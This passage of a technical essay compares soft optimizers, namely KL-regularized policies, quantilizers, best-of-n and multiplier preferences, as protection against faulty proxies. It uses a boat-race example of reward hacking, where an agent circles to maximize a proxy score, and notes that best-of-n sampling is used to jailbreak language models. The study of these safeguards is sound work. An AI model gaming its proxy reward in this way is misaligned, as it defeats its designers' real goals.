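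An agent becomes more cautious as λ rises and less cautious as θ rises, so a designer who confuses the two coefficients will adjust them in the wrong direction.

The multiplier agent takes the safe act every time only because nature moves after the agent chooses an act. If nature saw only the policy, as the adversary does in the reward games, the agent would do better by taking the risky act 20% of the time. Nature would then have to pick one model for the whole mixture, and because the agent rarely takes the risky act, nature would lower its chance of success only to 0.5. Both acts would then be worth 0.5, as the indifference condition requires, and the mixture would guarantee 0.51 once nature's penalty is included. The agent mixes to hedge against an unknown chance of success, so its behavior only resembles soft optimization. It has no base distribution, and if every act's payoff were certain,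 it would always take the best one.

### Variational preferences and Strzalecki's axioms

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, place the multiplier rule in a larger family. A person with *variational preferences* values an act at the smallest value, over all models m, of E_m[u] + J(m). The utility function u represents the person's attitude to risk, and the penalty J represents their attitude to ambiguity. Several familiar rules differ only in J:

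- If J is zero at m₀ and infinite elsewhere, the person maximizes expected utility.
- If J is zero on a set of models and infinite outside it, the person follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule.
- If J is θ·KL(m‖m₀), the person has multiplier preferences.
- If J is θ times half the chi-squared divergence, an act is worth its average utility minus its variance divided by 2θ, provided that no outcome is better than average by more than θ. In the example, the risky act is then worth 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

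A maxmin agent has *constraint preferences* if its set contains every model within a fixed KL divergence of m₀. Nature, like the quantilizer's adversary, then faces a fixed limit and no per-unit penalty. In the example, this agent takes the safe act once the limit exceeds about 0.02 nats, which is enough to lower the chance of success to 0.5.

Strzalecki proved that the variational preferences with a KL penalty, the multiplier preferences, are exactly those that satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, as long as at least three disjoint events matter to the person. This axiom from Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility concerns two acts that have the same results if some event happens. It says that a person's preference between the acts must not depend on what those shared results are.

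The exponential follows from the axioms, although neither set contains a logarithm or an exponential. Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks acts by an average, E_{m₀}[φ(u)], for some increasing function φ. The variational axioms imply that adding the same amount k to the utility of every outcome never changes the ranking. So for each k, φ(x + k) must equal aφ(x) + b for some constants a and b. Only linear and exponential increasing functions satisfy this, and those that also make the person averse to ambiguity have the form −e^{−x/θ}.

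It follows that no other divergence, including chi-squared, is compatible with the sure-thing principle. But this supports a KL penalty only on nature, because the axioms describe how a person ranks acts and contain no base distribution that the person should stay close to.

### Exponential risk aversion

Ranking acts by −θ·ln E_{m₀}[e^{−u/θ}] is the same as ranking them by E_{m₀}[−e^{−u/θ}], so the multiplier agent chooses like an expected-utility agent that trusts m₀ and is more averse to risk than u implies. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls the formula "multiplier preferences" when the decision maker distrusts the model and "risk-sensitive preferences" when the decision maker knows the probabilities and dislikes risk. If utility is normally distributed under m₀, the value of an act under both is its mean utility minus the variance of its utility divided by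 2θ.

Strzalecki notes that a multiplier agent and a risk-sensitive agent can't be told apart from choices whose outcomes depend only on events without known chances. They differ once some chances are known, because nature can't change those. He illustrates this with two urns of 100 red and black balls, one with 50 of each colour and the other with an unknown mixture. Suppose a winning bet on red is worth 1, a losing bet is worth 0, and θ = 0.5. If the multiplier agent's best guess for the unknown urn is also an even split, it values the bet at 0.5 with the known urn and at about 0.283 with the unknown one. A risk-sensitive agent values both bets at about 0.283. Most people prefer the known urn, as the multiplier agent does.

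An experimenter can also infer θ from the gap between the two values. The experimenter asks what sure amount a person would accept in place of each bet, works out u from the known urn, and then works out θ from the unknown one. The usual alternative is to use detection-error probabilities, which measure how easily data could distinguish nature's model from m₀.

The multiplier rule can produce the common choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn if nature changes the likelihood of each possible mixture, since every mixture gives red a chance of one third. If nature changes the chances of the three colours directly, the rule satisfies the sure-thing principle and can't produce those choices. They violate the principle because the bets on "red" and "black" differ from those on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" only in what they pay for yellow.

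### One choice or many

In a one-shot choice, doubt about the model acts like doubt about the reward, because both amount to a penalty on each action. Nature reduces the value of the risky act from 0.6 to 0.366 and leaves the safe act at 0.5. An adversary who subtracted 0.234 from the risky act's reward and nothing from the safe act's would produce the same choice.

The two games penalize different actions, however. With λ = 0.5, the KL adversary in the reward game lowers the reward for the risky act by about 0.05 and raises the reward for the safe one by about the same amount, because the agent takes the risky act more often than γ does. These changes don't depend on how variable an act's payoff is, whereas in the model game only that variability matters. Nature can't lower a payoff that is certain, and it can't lower the risky act's payoff by more than 0.6.

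In the boat race, circling earns a score of 2 with certainty. Doubt about the world model therefore doesn't lower its value, and a multiplier agent circles every time, for any θ. The agent predicts the game correctly, and the mistake is in the score. Pessimism about the world can prevent reward hacking only when the harm would also lower the proxy.

When an agent acts over many steps, altered dynamics change how often a given policy visits each state (its occupancy measure), so the agent may reach states that designers never saw when they tested the policy. An altered reward changes only how much reward the policy receives in the states it visits.

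When the doubt is about the world model, the penalty on a step also depends on the agent's later plans. Suppose the risky act leads with probability 0.6 to a room where the agent can earn 1, and otherwise to a room where it earns nothing. At θ = 0.5, model doubt lowers the value of this act by 0.234. If the agent learns to earn 2 in the first room, the penalty rises to 0.755, even though the step hasn't changed. An adversary who could change only the rewards would need a new cost function for every plan to have the same effect.

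QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* presents the many-step version as a zero-sum game. In each period nature shifts the mean of the random shocks by w, and the penalty grows with w². This is again a KL penalty, because shifting the mean of a standard normal shock by w gives a KL divergence of w²/2. Nature can either respond to the current state in each period or commit to a full plan at the start.

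### Entropy and changed dynamics

A penalty on the policy may still protect against changes in the world as a side effect. Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns agents that maximize reward plus entropy. It says that such an agent is protected against some changes in the dynamics, but with respect to a different reward from the one it trains on. To do well on a positive reward r over T steps, the agent should train on

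(1/T)·ln r + the entropy of the next state.

If J is the agent's total altered reward plus policy entropy in the original environment, then the agent's worst-case total of r plus policy entropy is at least T·e^{J}. This is a lower bound, whereas the result for rewards was an equality.

The logarithm makes the agent pessimistic. Raising r from 1 to 100 adds only 4.6 before the division by T, but as r approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The entropy term adds more reward in states where the next state is hard to predict, which an adversary should find harder to exploit. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, the term is constant and designers can drop it. Otherwise they must estimate it, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be difficult.

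The adversary has a budget for changing the dynamics, and making a likely transition unlikely uses more of it. The budget applies on average, so the adversary can change a few states a lot or many states a little. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy, which is why a larger entropy coefficient gives more protection. They leave open whether the protection extends to KL limits on the model, which are common in robust control.

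The bound can be too high to be a valid guarantee. Consider a single step with two actions, one possible next state and a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The altered reward is 0 and the entropy of a uniform choice is ln 2, so the bound is e^{ln 2} = 2, but the agent's actual reward plus entropy is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The same constant, ln N for N actions, inflated the entropy version of the reward game. Replacing the entropy with a KL penalty towards a uniform base distribution lowers the bound to 1 in this case, which is what the agent receives.

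The experiments are better evidence of protection than the bound. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without the entropy term and then changed the environment:

- In a task that involved pushing a puck to a goal, they added an obstacle after training. The agent trained without entropy almost always hit it, while the one trained with entropy often went around it.
- When they moved the puck partway through an attempt, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger disturbances.
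- In a task that involved inserting a peg, they searched for the worst position of the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only a little. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the agent trained with entropy still succeeded, and neither did when the hole moved further.

They attribute the difference to the entropy agent having learned many routes to the goal, some of which still worked after the change. A KL penalty towards a base distribution provides this variety only if the base distribution already contains it. An agent that stays close to a demonstrator who always takes the same route would probably hit the obstacle too.

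### KL terms on both the policy and the model

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, combine the two penalties. Their agent has a base policy γ and a belief μ, which gives a probability to each candidate model of the environment. Nature can change the belief, at a price of θ per nat, after seeing the action. Let R(a) be the expected reward of action a under one candidate model, including later rewards if there are several steps. Each action is then worth

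F(a) = −θ·ln E_μ[e^{−R(a)/θ}],

and the agent's policy is proportional to γ(a)·e^{F(a)/λ}.

The outer formula is the KL-regularized policy with F in place of U. In the limit as λ goes to zero, the agent maximizes F. It is then an ordinary Bayesian planner if θ is infinite, and it considers only the worst candidate model if θ is close to zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues also allow a friendly nature that shifts the belief towards the best case, which can encourage exploration. With a friendly nature and a coefficient of the same size, 0.5 per nat, the risky act in the example would have a value of 0.79. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every state converges to a unique solution for any combination of the two coefficients.

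Nature changes only the belief about which model is right, so two actions with the same 60% chance of success can have different values. The table uses λ = θ = 0.5 and a uniform base distribution.

| What the agent believes about the risky act | Value of the act | How often the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of success is exactly 0.6 | 0.600 | 55% |
| The chance is either 0.9 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.515 | 51% |
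| It always succeeds (probability 0.6) or always fails | 0.366 | 43% |

The first row involves only risk. The other two add ambiguity about which model is right, which nature exploits. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes both from *misspecification*, where the models themselves give flawed probabilities. The agent has no protection against misspecification if its belief gives the true model zero weight, because moving any weight to that model would make the KL divergence infinite.

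Grau-Moya and colleagues justify the penalty on the policy as a limit on the agent's ability to compute, and the penalty on the model as distrust of the belief. By the duality for reward errors, the two penalties can also be read as two adversaries, one who changes the rewards and one who changes the belief.

The two penalties can pull in opposite directions. Suppose γ takes the risky act 90% of the time and the agent believes the act either always succeeds or always fails. At λ = 0.5, an agent that trusts its belief takes the risky act 92% of the time. This falls to 87% with θ = 0.5, and to 77% as θ approaches zero. The safe act is then more than twice as likely as under γ, so distrusting its model has moved the agent away from the behaviour its designers trust.

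## The KL penalty as the price of processing information

Grau-Moya and colleagues treat the penalty on the policy as a limit on the agent's ability to compute. Here there is no adversary, and the proxy can be perfect. The agent starts from γ because it has not yet thought about the problem. Moving away from γ takes computational effort, so the objective subtracts λ for each nat of KL divergence.

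### Where the logarithm comes from

An antelope that compared every escape route would be eaten before it chose one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this example to argue that a theory of choice should include the cost of choosing. They describe deliberation as narrowing a set of possibilities to a subset. If the subset had probability x beforehand, they assume that the cost of narrowing:

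- depends only on x;
- rises as x falls;
- is the same whether the agent narrows in one step or several.

Narrowing to a tenth twice leaves a hundredth, so the penalty for reaching a hundredth must be twice the penalty for reaching a tenth. Only a penalty of λ·ln(1/x) for narrowing to a fraction x, with some positive λ, meets all three conditions.

Ortega and Braun's physical model is a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction x of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to ln(1/x). At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far less than real computers use. They let each device have its own conversion factor, so λ can also stand for time, money or computing effort.

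Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, turn the narrowing into a search. The agent draws actions from γ, accepts action a with probability s(a), and continues until it accepts one. If S is the overall chance of accepting a draw, the agent needs 1/S draws on average, and the search costs λ·ln(1/S). Accepted actions have the distribution p(a) = γ(a)·s(a)/S. Taking logarithms and averaging under p gives

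λ·ln(1/S) = λ·KL(p‖γ) + E_p[λ·ln(1/s)].

They then define utility by how readily the agent accepts an action, U(a) = C − λ·ln(1/s(a)), where C is the highest utility available. Substituting this gives

E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ) = C − λ·ln(1/S).

The left-hand side is the KL-regularized objective, which Ortega and Braun call the *free energy* after its counterpart in physics. Solving the definition of U for s shows that the agent accepts an action a with probability e^{(U(a) − C)/λ}, so its accepted actions follow the usual exponential formula.

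In the running example at λ = 0.1, the agent accepts 37% of the draws that score 0.9 and 0.7% of those that score 0.5. It needs 10 draws on average, so its value is 1 − 0.1·ln 10 = 0.77, which is also its guarantee against the KL adversary.

The agent does not calculate this trade-off. Ortega and Braun point out that weighing the resources spent on thinking against its benefits is a harder problem than the original one, and that solving it would take resources of its own, and so on without end. In their account, the agent tries to maximize U until its resources run out, and its choices look like the optimum of the free energy only to an outside observer. Ortega and Lee describe the agent the same way before they add their imaginary adversary. Ortega and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how this information cost relates to a computer's use of time and memory.

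### When the agent chooses its own default

The economist Christopher Sims developed *rational inattention*, a theory in which people decide how much to find out before they act. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies it to a choice among separate options with uncertain payoffs. The decision maker may study the payoffs in any way, but λ is subtracted from their own payoff for each nat by which the study is expected to reduce their uncertainty. If they learn by asking yes-or-no questions, the amount subtracted is proportional to the expected number of questions.

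Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy chooses option i, when the payoffs are v, with probability proportional to

P⁰(i)·e^{v(i)/λ}.

This is the KL-regularized formula with P⁰ in place of γ. But P⁰(i) is the probability of choosing i averaged over all the payoffs the decision maker considers possible, so it is part of the strategy. The best P⁰ maximizes the average, over those payoffs, of the KL-regularized agent's value, λ·ln Σ P⁰(i)·e^{v(i)/λ}.

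A simplified version of their travel example shows the effect. A train has a known value, and a bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). With λ = 0.5:

| Value of the train | P⁰ for the bus | Takes the bus if it is fast | Takes the bus if it is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the train is worth 0.8, the traveller chooses not to find out about the bus. A KL-regularized agent whose γ gives each option probability 1/2 would still take a fast bus 60% of the time.

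A default that the agent chooses does not protect against a faulty proxy. In the boat race, circling always has a proxy score of 2, so a rationally inattentive agent has nothing to learn, and its best default is to circle every time, whatever the value of λ. The base distribution protects the designers only because they fix it without reference to the proxy.

The theory avoids one weakness of the entropy penalty, which treats every listed option as equally trustworthy. Suppose the train is worth 0.5 and a second bus, identical to the first, appears. The entropy-regularized agent's chance of taking a fast bus rises from 73% to 84%. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive agent ignores the duplicate. A KL-regularized agent's chance of taking a fast bus also stays the same if its designers split γ's probability for the bus between the two copies.

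The exponential formula alone doesn't show that an agent is saving effort. Matějka and McKay note that it also arises when people misjudge payoffs by random amounts with a particular distribution. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to the use of entropy as the measure of information and shows that rational inattention can lead to other choice rules.

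### Paying by the draw

Best-of-n sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of n draws from γ, limits effort more directly. Ortega and Braun use it to model a person who settles for an option that is good enough. In their example, the person draws balls numbered between 1 and 10 from an urn and keeps the highest number. Each extra draw helps less than the one before, and with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35.

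If no two actions have the same score, best-of-n has a density ratio of

n·F(a)^{n−1},

where F(a) is the fraction of γ that scores no higher than a. This is the KL-regularized formula with ln F in place of U and λ = 1/(n − 1). Like a quantilizer, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the actions.

Researchers often calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from γ as ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. If γ produces two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. The paper also proves that best-of-n beats a single fresh draw from γ at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

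The running example has a continuous range of scores, so the formula is exact there. The table compares three ways of using ten draws.

| | Best of 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL-regularized, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from γ | Always 10 | 10 on average | 10 on average |
| What the agent must know beforehand | Nothing | The cut-off score | The highest possible score |
| Average U | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
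| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.40 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Guarantee with k = 0.005 | 0.859 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Best-of-10 averages 0.9091, almost the highest average possible at its KL divergence of 1.40 nats. The KL-regularized agent with the same divergence (λ ≈ 0.09) averages 0.9095, while a quantilizer limited to 1.40 nats averages 0.877.

However, the quantilizer has the highest average score for a given average number of draws. Any agent that chooses among its own draws, as best-of-n does, has a density ratio no greater than its average number of draws, and by Taylor's optimality theorem the quantilizer is optimal under that cap. This weakens the case for the exponential formula as a model of search. If U is given in advance and the agent is penalized for its draws, by either λ times the logarithm of their average number or a fixed amount per draw, the quantilizer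 is the best policy. Ortega and colleagues get the exponential formula because their definition of utility already includes part of the search penalty.

If each draw reduces the score by a fixed amount k, a q-quantilizer that knows its cut-off has an expected net score equal to its average score minus k/q. This is also its guarantee against Taylor's adversary. A designer who fears an average error of 0.005 and a searcher who loses 0.005 per draw therefore both choose q = 0.1. So the quantilizer can also be interpreted in terms of effort, and the searcher can use the equation for its cut-off to decide when to stop looking.

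A quantilizer limited to a fixed number of draws may not find an action above its cut-off. With q = 0.1 and 50 draws, this happens 0.5% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the general result that N draws can approximate any policy with a density ratio of at most M, with an error that shrinks exponentially in N/M. It also applies the best-of-N cap to reward models. If a reward model misjudges comparisons between responses at some average rate under γ, selection raises that rate at most N-fold, just as Taylor's bound limits the increase in cost. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the corresponding limits for Rényi divergences. For best-of-10, the order-2 limit implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 4.3, compared with 9 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

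### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

A q-quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q) nats, or log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶. One objection to quantilizers is that they perform about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to that many bits, so if limiting an AI's output isn't enough to make it safe, neither is quantilizing.

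The argument for the equivalence has two halves:

1. Suppose γ favours actions with short descriptions, so that any action describable in n bits has a probability of at least 2^{−(n+c)}, for some constant c. Take the best action that n bits can describe. A quantilizer with q = 2^{−(n+c)} samples only actions that score at least as high, so it does at least as well as the n-bit maximizer.
2. Suppose the maximizer has a fixed list of pseudo-random draws from γ. One of the first few multiples of 1/q entries is almost certainly in the top fraction q, and the maximizer can name it with log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

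The second half turns the maximizer into a best-of-n sampler. In the running example, indexing a list of 20 draws takes 4.3 bits, and the best draw averages 0.952, slightly above the 0.1-quantilizer's 0.95.

The argument shows that quantilizing limits how much the agent can select for a high score. But it compares the two agents only by that score, even though their hidden costs can differ greatly.

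If its list is fixed, the maximizer takes the same action every time, so it has no guarantee against Taylor's adversary when γ covers a continuous range. Drawing a new list each time limits the density ratio to 20, which gives a guarantee of about 0.85.

The constants also matter more for cost than for score. Ten extra bits matter little in a comparison of performance, but they raise the limit on the density ratio, and therefore the worst-case cost, about a thousandfold.

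Finally, the first half of the objection depends on what γ is. If γ favours short computer programs, a quantilizer may well choose one that does serious damage, and the objection is sound. But Taylor's proposal uses a distribution of human-like actions, in which a harmful program can be extremely rare however short it is. A limit on output length doesn't distinguish between the two cases, whereas a quantilizer's expected harm depends directly on how often actions drawn from γ are harmful.

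### Softness that the agent would pay to remove

If λ is the price of processing information, the agent is better off when λ falls. In the running example, the KL-regularized agent's value rises from 0.77 at λ = 0.1 to 0.95 at λ = 0.01, so an agent that could reason about its own limits would sacrifice up to 0.18 in value for that reduction in λ. Under the worst-case interpretation, λ describes errors in the proxy, which faster computers don't correct.

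A searcher who limits the number of draws and a designer who fears proxy errors can both choose the 0.1-quantilizer. If the searcher's penalty per draw falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, its best quantile falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Its average proxy score rises to 0.995, but if the proxy can still be wrong by 0.005 on average, its guaranteed true utility falls from 0.90 to 0.495. The designer would therefore keep q = 0.1 with this proxy and try to improve the proxy instead. If the average error fell to 0.00125, lowering q to 0.05 would raise the guarantee to 0.95.

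An agent that is mild only because it is short of resources is therefore a maximizer stopped early. Ortega and colleagues assume that the agent can't reason about its own limits, so it may not seek more resources, but people can still supply them. People commonly use best-of-n to get better answers from a language model by spending more computation. Beirami and colleagues point out that people also use it for jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its developers tried to prevent). A response with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws.

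The need to save computation also doesn't explain why developers add a KL penalty when they train language models, since removing this term from the training objective would save computation. Beirami and colleagues argue instead that a small divergence is desirable because it largely preserves the reference model's abilities. That is a reason to value γ itself, and it would still apply if computation were unlimited.

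## The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

A designer who wants to keep what is already good in γ can arrive at the KL-regularized policy without assuming an adversary or limited computation. In Bayesian terms, γ is the *prior*, the distribution held before seeing evidence. The proxy score supplies the evidence, and the KL-regularized policy is the *posterior*, the prior updated on that evidence.

### Conditioning on success

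Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out this approach, known as *control as inference*. It adds a yes-or-no variable O to the problem, where O = 1 means that an action counts as optimal, and defines the *likelihood*, the chance that O = 1 given the action, as

Pr(O = 1 | a) = e^{U(a)/λ}.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the scores must never be positive. If U has an upper limit, designers can subtract the highest score from every score without changing the policy. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales:

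Pr(a | O = 1) = γ(a)·e^{U(a)/λ}/Z.

In the boat race at λ = 1, the shifted scores are −2 for running aground, −1 for finishing and 0 for circling, so the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying them by γ's probabilities gives 0.068, 0.147 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.315, the chance that a draw from γ counts as optimal. Dividing by 0.315 gives the posterior probabilities 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, which are the KL-regularized agent's probabilities. The likelihood is also the acceptance probability in Ortega and colleagues' search, so that search samples from this posterior.

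A language model can produce far too many texts for anyone to add up Z, so developers look for the closest policy that their model can represent. For any policy p,

ln Pr(O = 1) ≥ E_p[U]/λ − KL(p‖γ).

The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*, and multiplying it by λ gives the KL-regularized objective. The gap between the two sides is KL(p‖p*), where p* is the posterior. Maximizing the objective therefore brings p as close to the posterior as the model allows. Statisticians call this method *variational inference*.

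### Why an exponential?

Nobody observes O, and no fact about boats implies that finishing the race has a 37% chance of being optimal. Levine grants that the formula may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary" but defends it on the grounds that it produces a natural posterior. One point in its favour is that the exponential turns a sum of rewards over several steps into a product of probabilities, so two plans with the same total reward have the same chance of being optimal at all steps.

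Other likelihoods give other soft optimizers. Any policy with a bounded density ratio is the posterior for some likelihood, namely the density ratio divided by its largest value.

| Likelihood that an action counts as optimal | Posterior |
|---|---|
| e^{U/λ}, with the highest score shifted to 0 | KL-regularized policy |
| 1 in the top fraction q of γ, 0 below it | Quantilizer |
| Chance that n − 1 other draws from γ all score lower | Best-of-n |

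The exponential likelihood behind the KL-regularized policy is a convention, unlike the best-of-n likelihood, which is the probability of a real event. Quantilizers and best-of-n samplers are also posteriors, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer the KL-regularized policy to either.

The word "optimal" can also mislead, because the posterior need not resemble the agent's actual probability that an action is best. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with an example. In a ten-action version, one action gives a reward of 1, eight give 0.999, and the last either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability. The last action has a 50% chance of being the best, but its average reward is 0, and standard control as inference uses only that average. At λ = 0.2 with a uniform γ, the agent takes it about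 once in 1,300 choices. Trying it once would lose 1.5 on average compared with already knowing its reward, and would reveal that reward for all later choices.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism and attributes the formula's popularity to mathematical convenience. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that these methods still work very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. The probabilities can then serve as dummy variables in a calculation.

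### The case for treating fine-tuning as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this framework to the fine-tuning of language models. They first note that, without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. They call this *distribution collapse* and cite falling fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation.

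This problem is separate from reward hacking. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could write only one text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a user may care only about the best output for a task such as summarizing a document, but they argue that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

With the penalty, training amounts to matching a target distribution, the posterior. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the problem of choosing the target, which they call modelling, from the problem of producing samples from it, which they call inference. A developer whose model misbehaves can then ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it. The target need not be exponential. To stop a chatbot from ever cursing, developers can use γ restricted to texts without curses as the target,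 and produce its samples by sampling from γ and discarding any text that contains a curse.

Their main argument is that maximizing reward alone leads to collapse, while minimizing divergence works well even without reward maximization. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the target instead of the policy. They conclude that KL-penalized training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

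This is a good argument against describing such training as plain reward maximization, but a weaker one against the worst-case interpretation, which also explains why a policy should stay near γ. Both methods in the comparison aim at a target built from γ, so their success may show only that staying close to γ is useful.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given, although that model is only a proxy that a language model can exploit. In the boat race, the posterior gives circling a 32% probability whether or not the game score is the right objective, because Bayes' rule takes the score as evidence. They also say that the account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ and doesn't yet explain why, in earlier experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

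If scores are normally distributed under γ with standard deviation s, the posterior raises the average score by s²/λ at a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²), so the gain is s·√(2·KL). But a policy partway through training need not be the posterior for any λ. The relationship also follows from the exponential formula however that formula is derived, so it isn't evidence for the Bayesian account over the others.

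### When training misses the posterior

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. Later work suggests that the exact posterior preserves both, but the trained model does not always do so.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) covers models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Training made models less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts, whether it used the usual KL penalty or none. The penalized models did even worse on problems outside the training domain. Models trained with the KL penalty in the opposite direction, averaged under the original model, produced several styles of solution, while those trained with the usual penalty produced only one.

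Dymetman (2026) offers an explanation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the posterior approaches γ restricted to correct answers as λ falls. This limit is a quantilizer whose q equals the share of γ's answers that are correct. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution, but any model can easily memorize one correct answer. At a small λ, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours memorization.

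Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The model's choice of the last token can depend only on the middle one, so it can't learn the rule. About 35% of γ's sequences are correct.

- At λ = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token.
- At λ = 0.1, it puts 97% on one sequence.
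- The ideal posterior would give about half its probability to the six other correct sequences.

The same small model could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution, but with lower accuracy. The version that covers the ideal distribution best, measured by the KL divergence averaged under that distribution, is correct only 39% of the time, barely above γ. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, but it does show that when the model is limited and λ is small, the model "closest to the posterior" can still be very different from it.

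### Optimism about luck

When the consequences of an action are uncertain, conditioning on success (O = 1) changes the agent's beliefs about the outcome as well as its choice of action. In the earlier example, a safe act is worth 0.5, a risky act pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and γ picks each half the time. At λ = 0.5, exact inference gives the risky act a value of 0.79, the same as under Grau-Moya and colleagues' friendly nature, and the agent takes it 64% of the time. Given the risky act and O = 1, the posterior probability that it pays 1 is 0.92, so the agent plans as if the act were more likely to pay off than it is.

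Levine describes this as risk-seeking and warns that it can lead to disastrous outcomes. The remedy is to hold outcome probabilities at their true values and let inference change only the policy. This gives the usual KL-regularized objective, under which the agent takes the risky act 55% of the time. Levine finds the correction "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from pure inference.

### Uncertain rewards

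If the reward of each action is known, Bayesian inference and worst-case optimization give the same policy. Hahami and colleagues show that the policies differ when the reward is uncertain. Suppose the designers have a probability distribution over the reward r of each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then need a single score to replace U.

Under inference, the chance that a response counts as optimal is the average of e^{r/λ} over the possible rewards. The matching score is

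λ·ln E[e^{r/λ}], which equals μ + σ²/(2λ) for a normal distribution.

Under the worst case, an adversary alters the designers' distribution at a price of λ per nat, as in multiplier preferences, and the score is

−λ·ln E[e^{−r/λ}], which equals μ − σ²/(2λ) for a normal distribution.

The two formulas differ only in their signs but have opposite effects. Suppose response X has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while response Y has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table uses λ = 0.2.

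| | Score of X | Score of Y | Preference relative to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1.9 | 0.925 | X by 131 to 1 |
| Mean only | 1.0 | 0.9 | X by 1.6 to 1 |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 0.875 | Y by 48 to 1 |

If γ produces only X and Y, each half the time, the agent picks X 99% of the time under inference, 62% using the mean, and 2% under the worst case.

Conditioning on O = 1 raises the expected reward of X from 1.0 to 2.8, three standard deviations above its mean. The adversary lowers it from 1.0 by the same amount, to −0.8, and adding the penalty of 0.9 gives the score of 0.1. Y's expected reward changes by only 0.05 in either direction.

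Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic score the Bayesian-optimal way to use an uncertain reward model under the exponential likelihood, if robustness isn't a concern. But an ordinary Bayesian who maximizes expected utility would use the mean reward. So would an agent that applied Levine's remedy to rewards, keeping its beliefs about them fixed and letting inference change only the policy. The optimism comes from treating O = 1 as evidence about how good a response is, although nobody has observed that O = 1.

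Optimism can still help an agent that learns from the results of its actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend averaging the exponential this way, in a method called *K-learning*, because it encourages an agent to try actions it is unsure of. In the ten-action example, it raises the chance of taking the unknown action from about one in 1,300 to 89%. The agent then sees the true payoff and can correct its mistake. A language model's training uses only the reward model's score, so if X is bad, nothing corrects the error.

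### Ensembles of reward models

Designers can estimate σ by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the models' scores:

- take the mean;
- take the lowest score;
- take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance.

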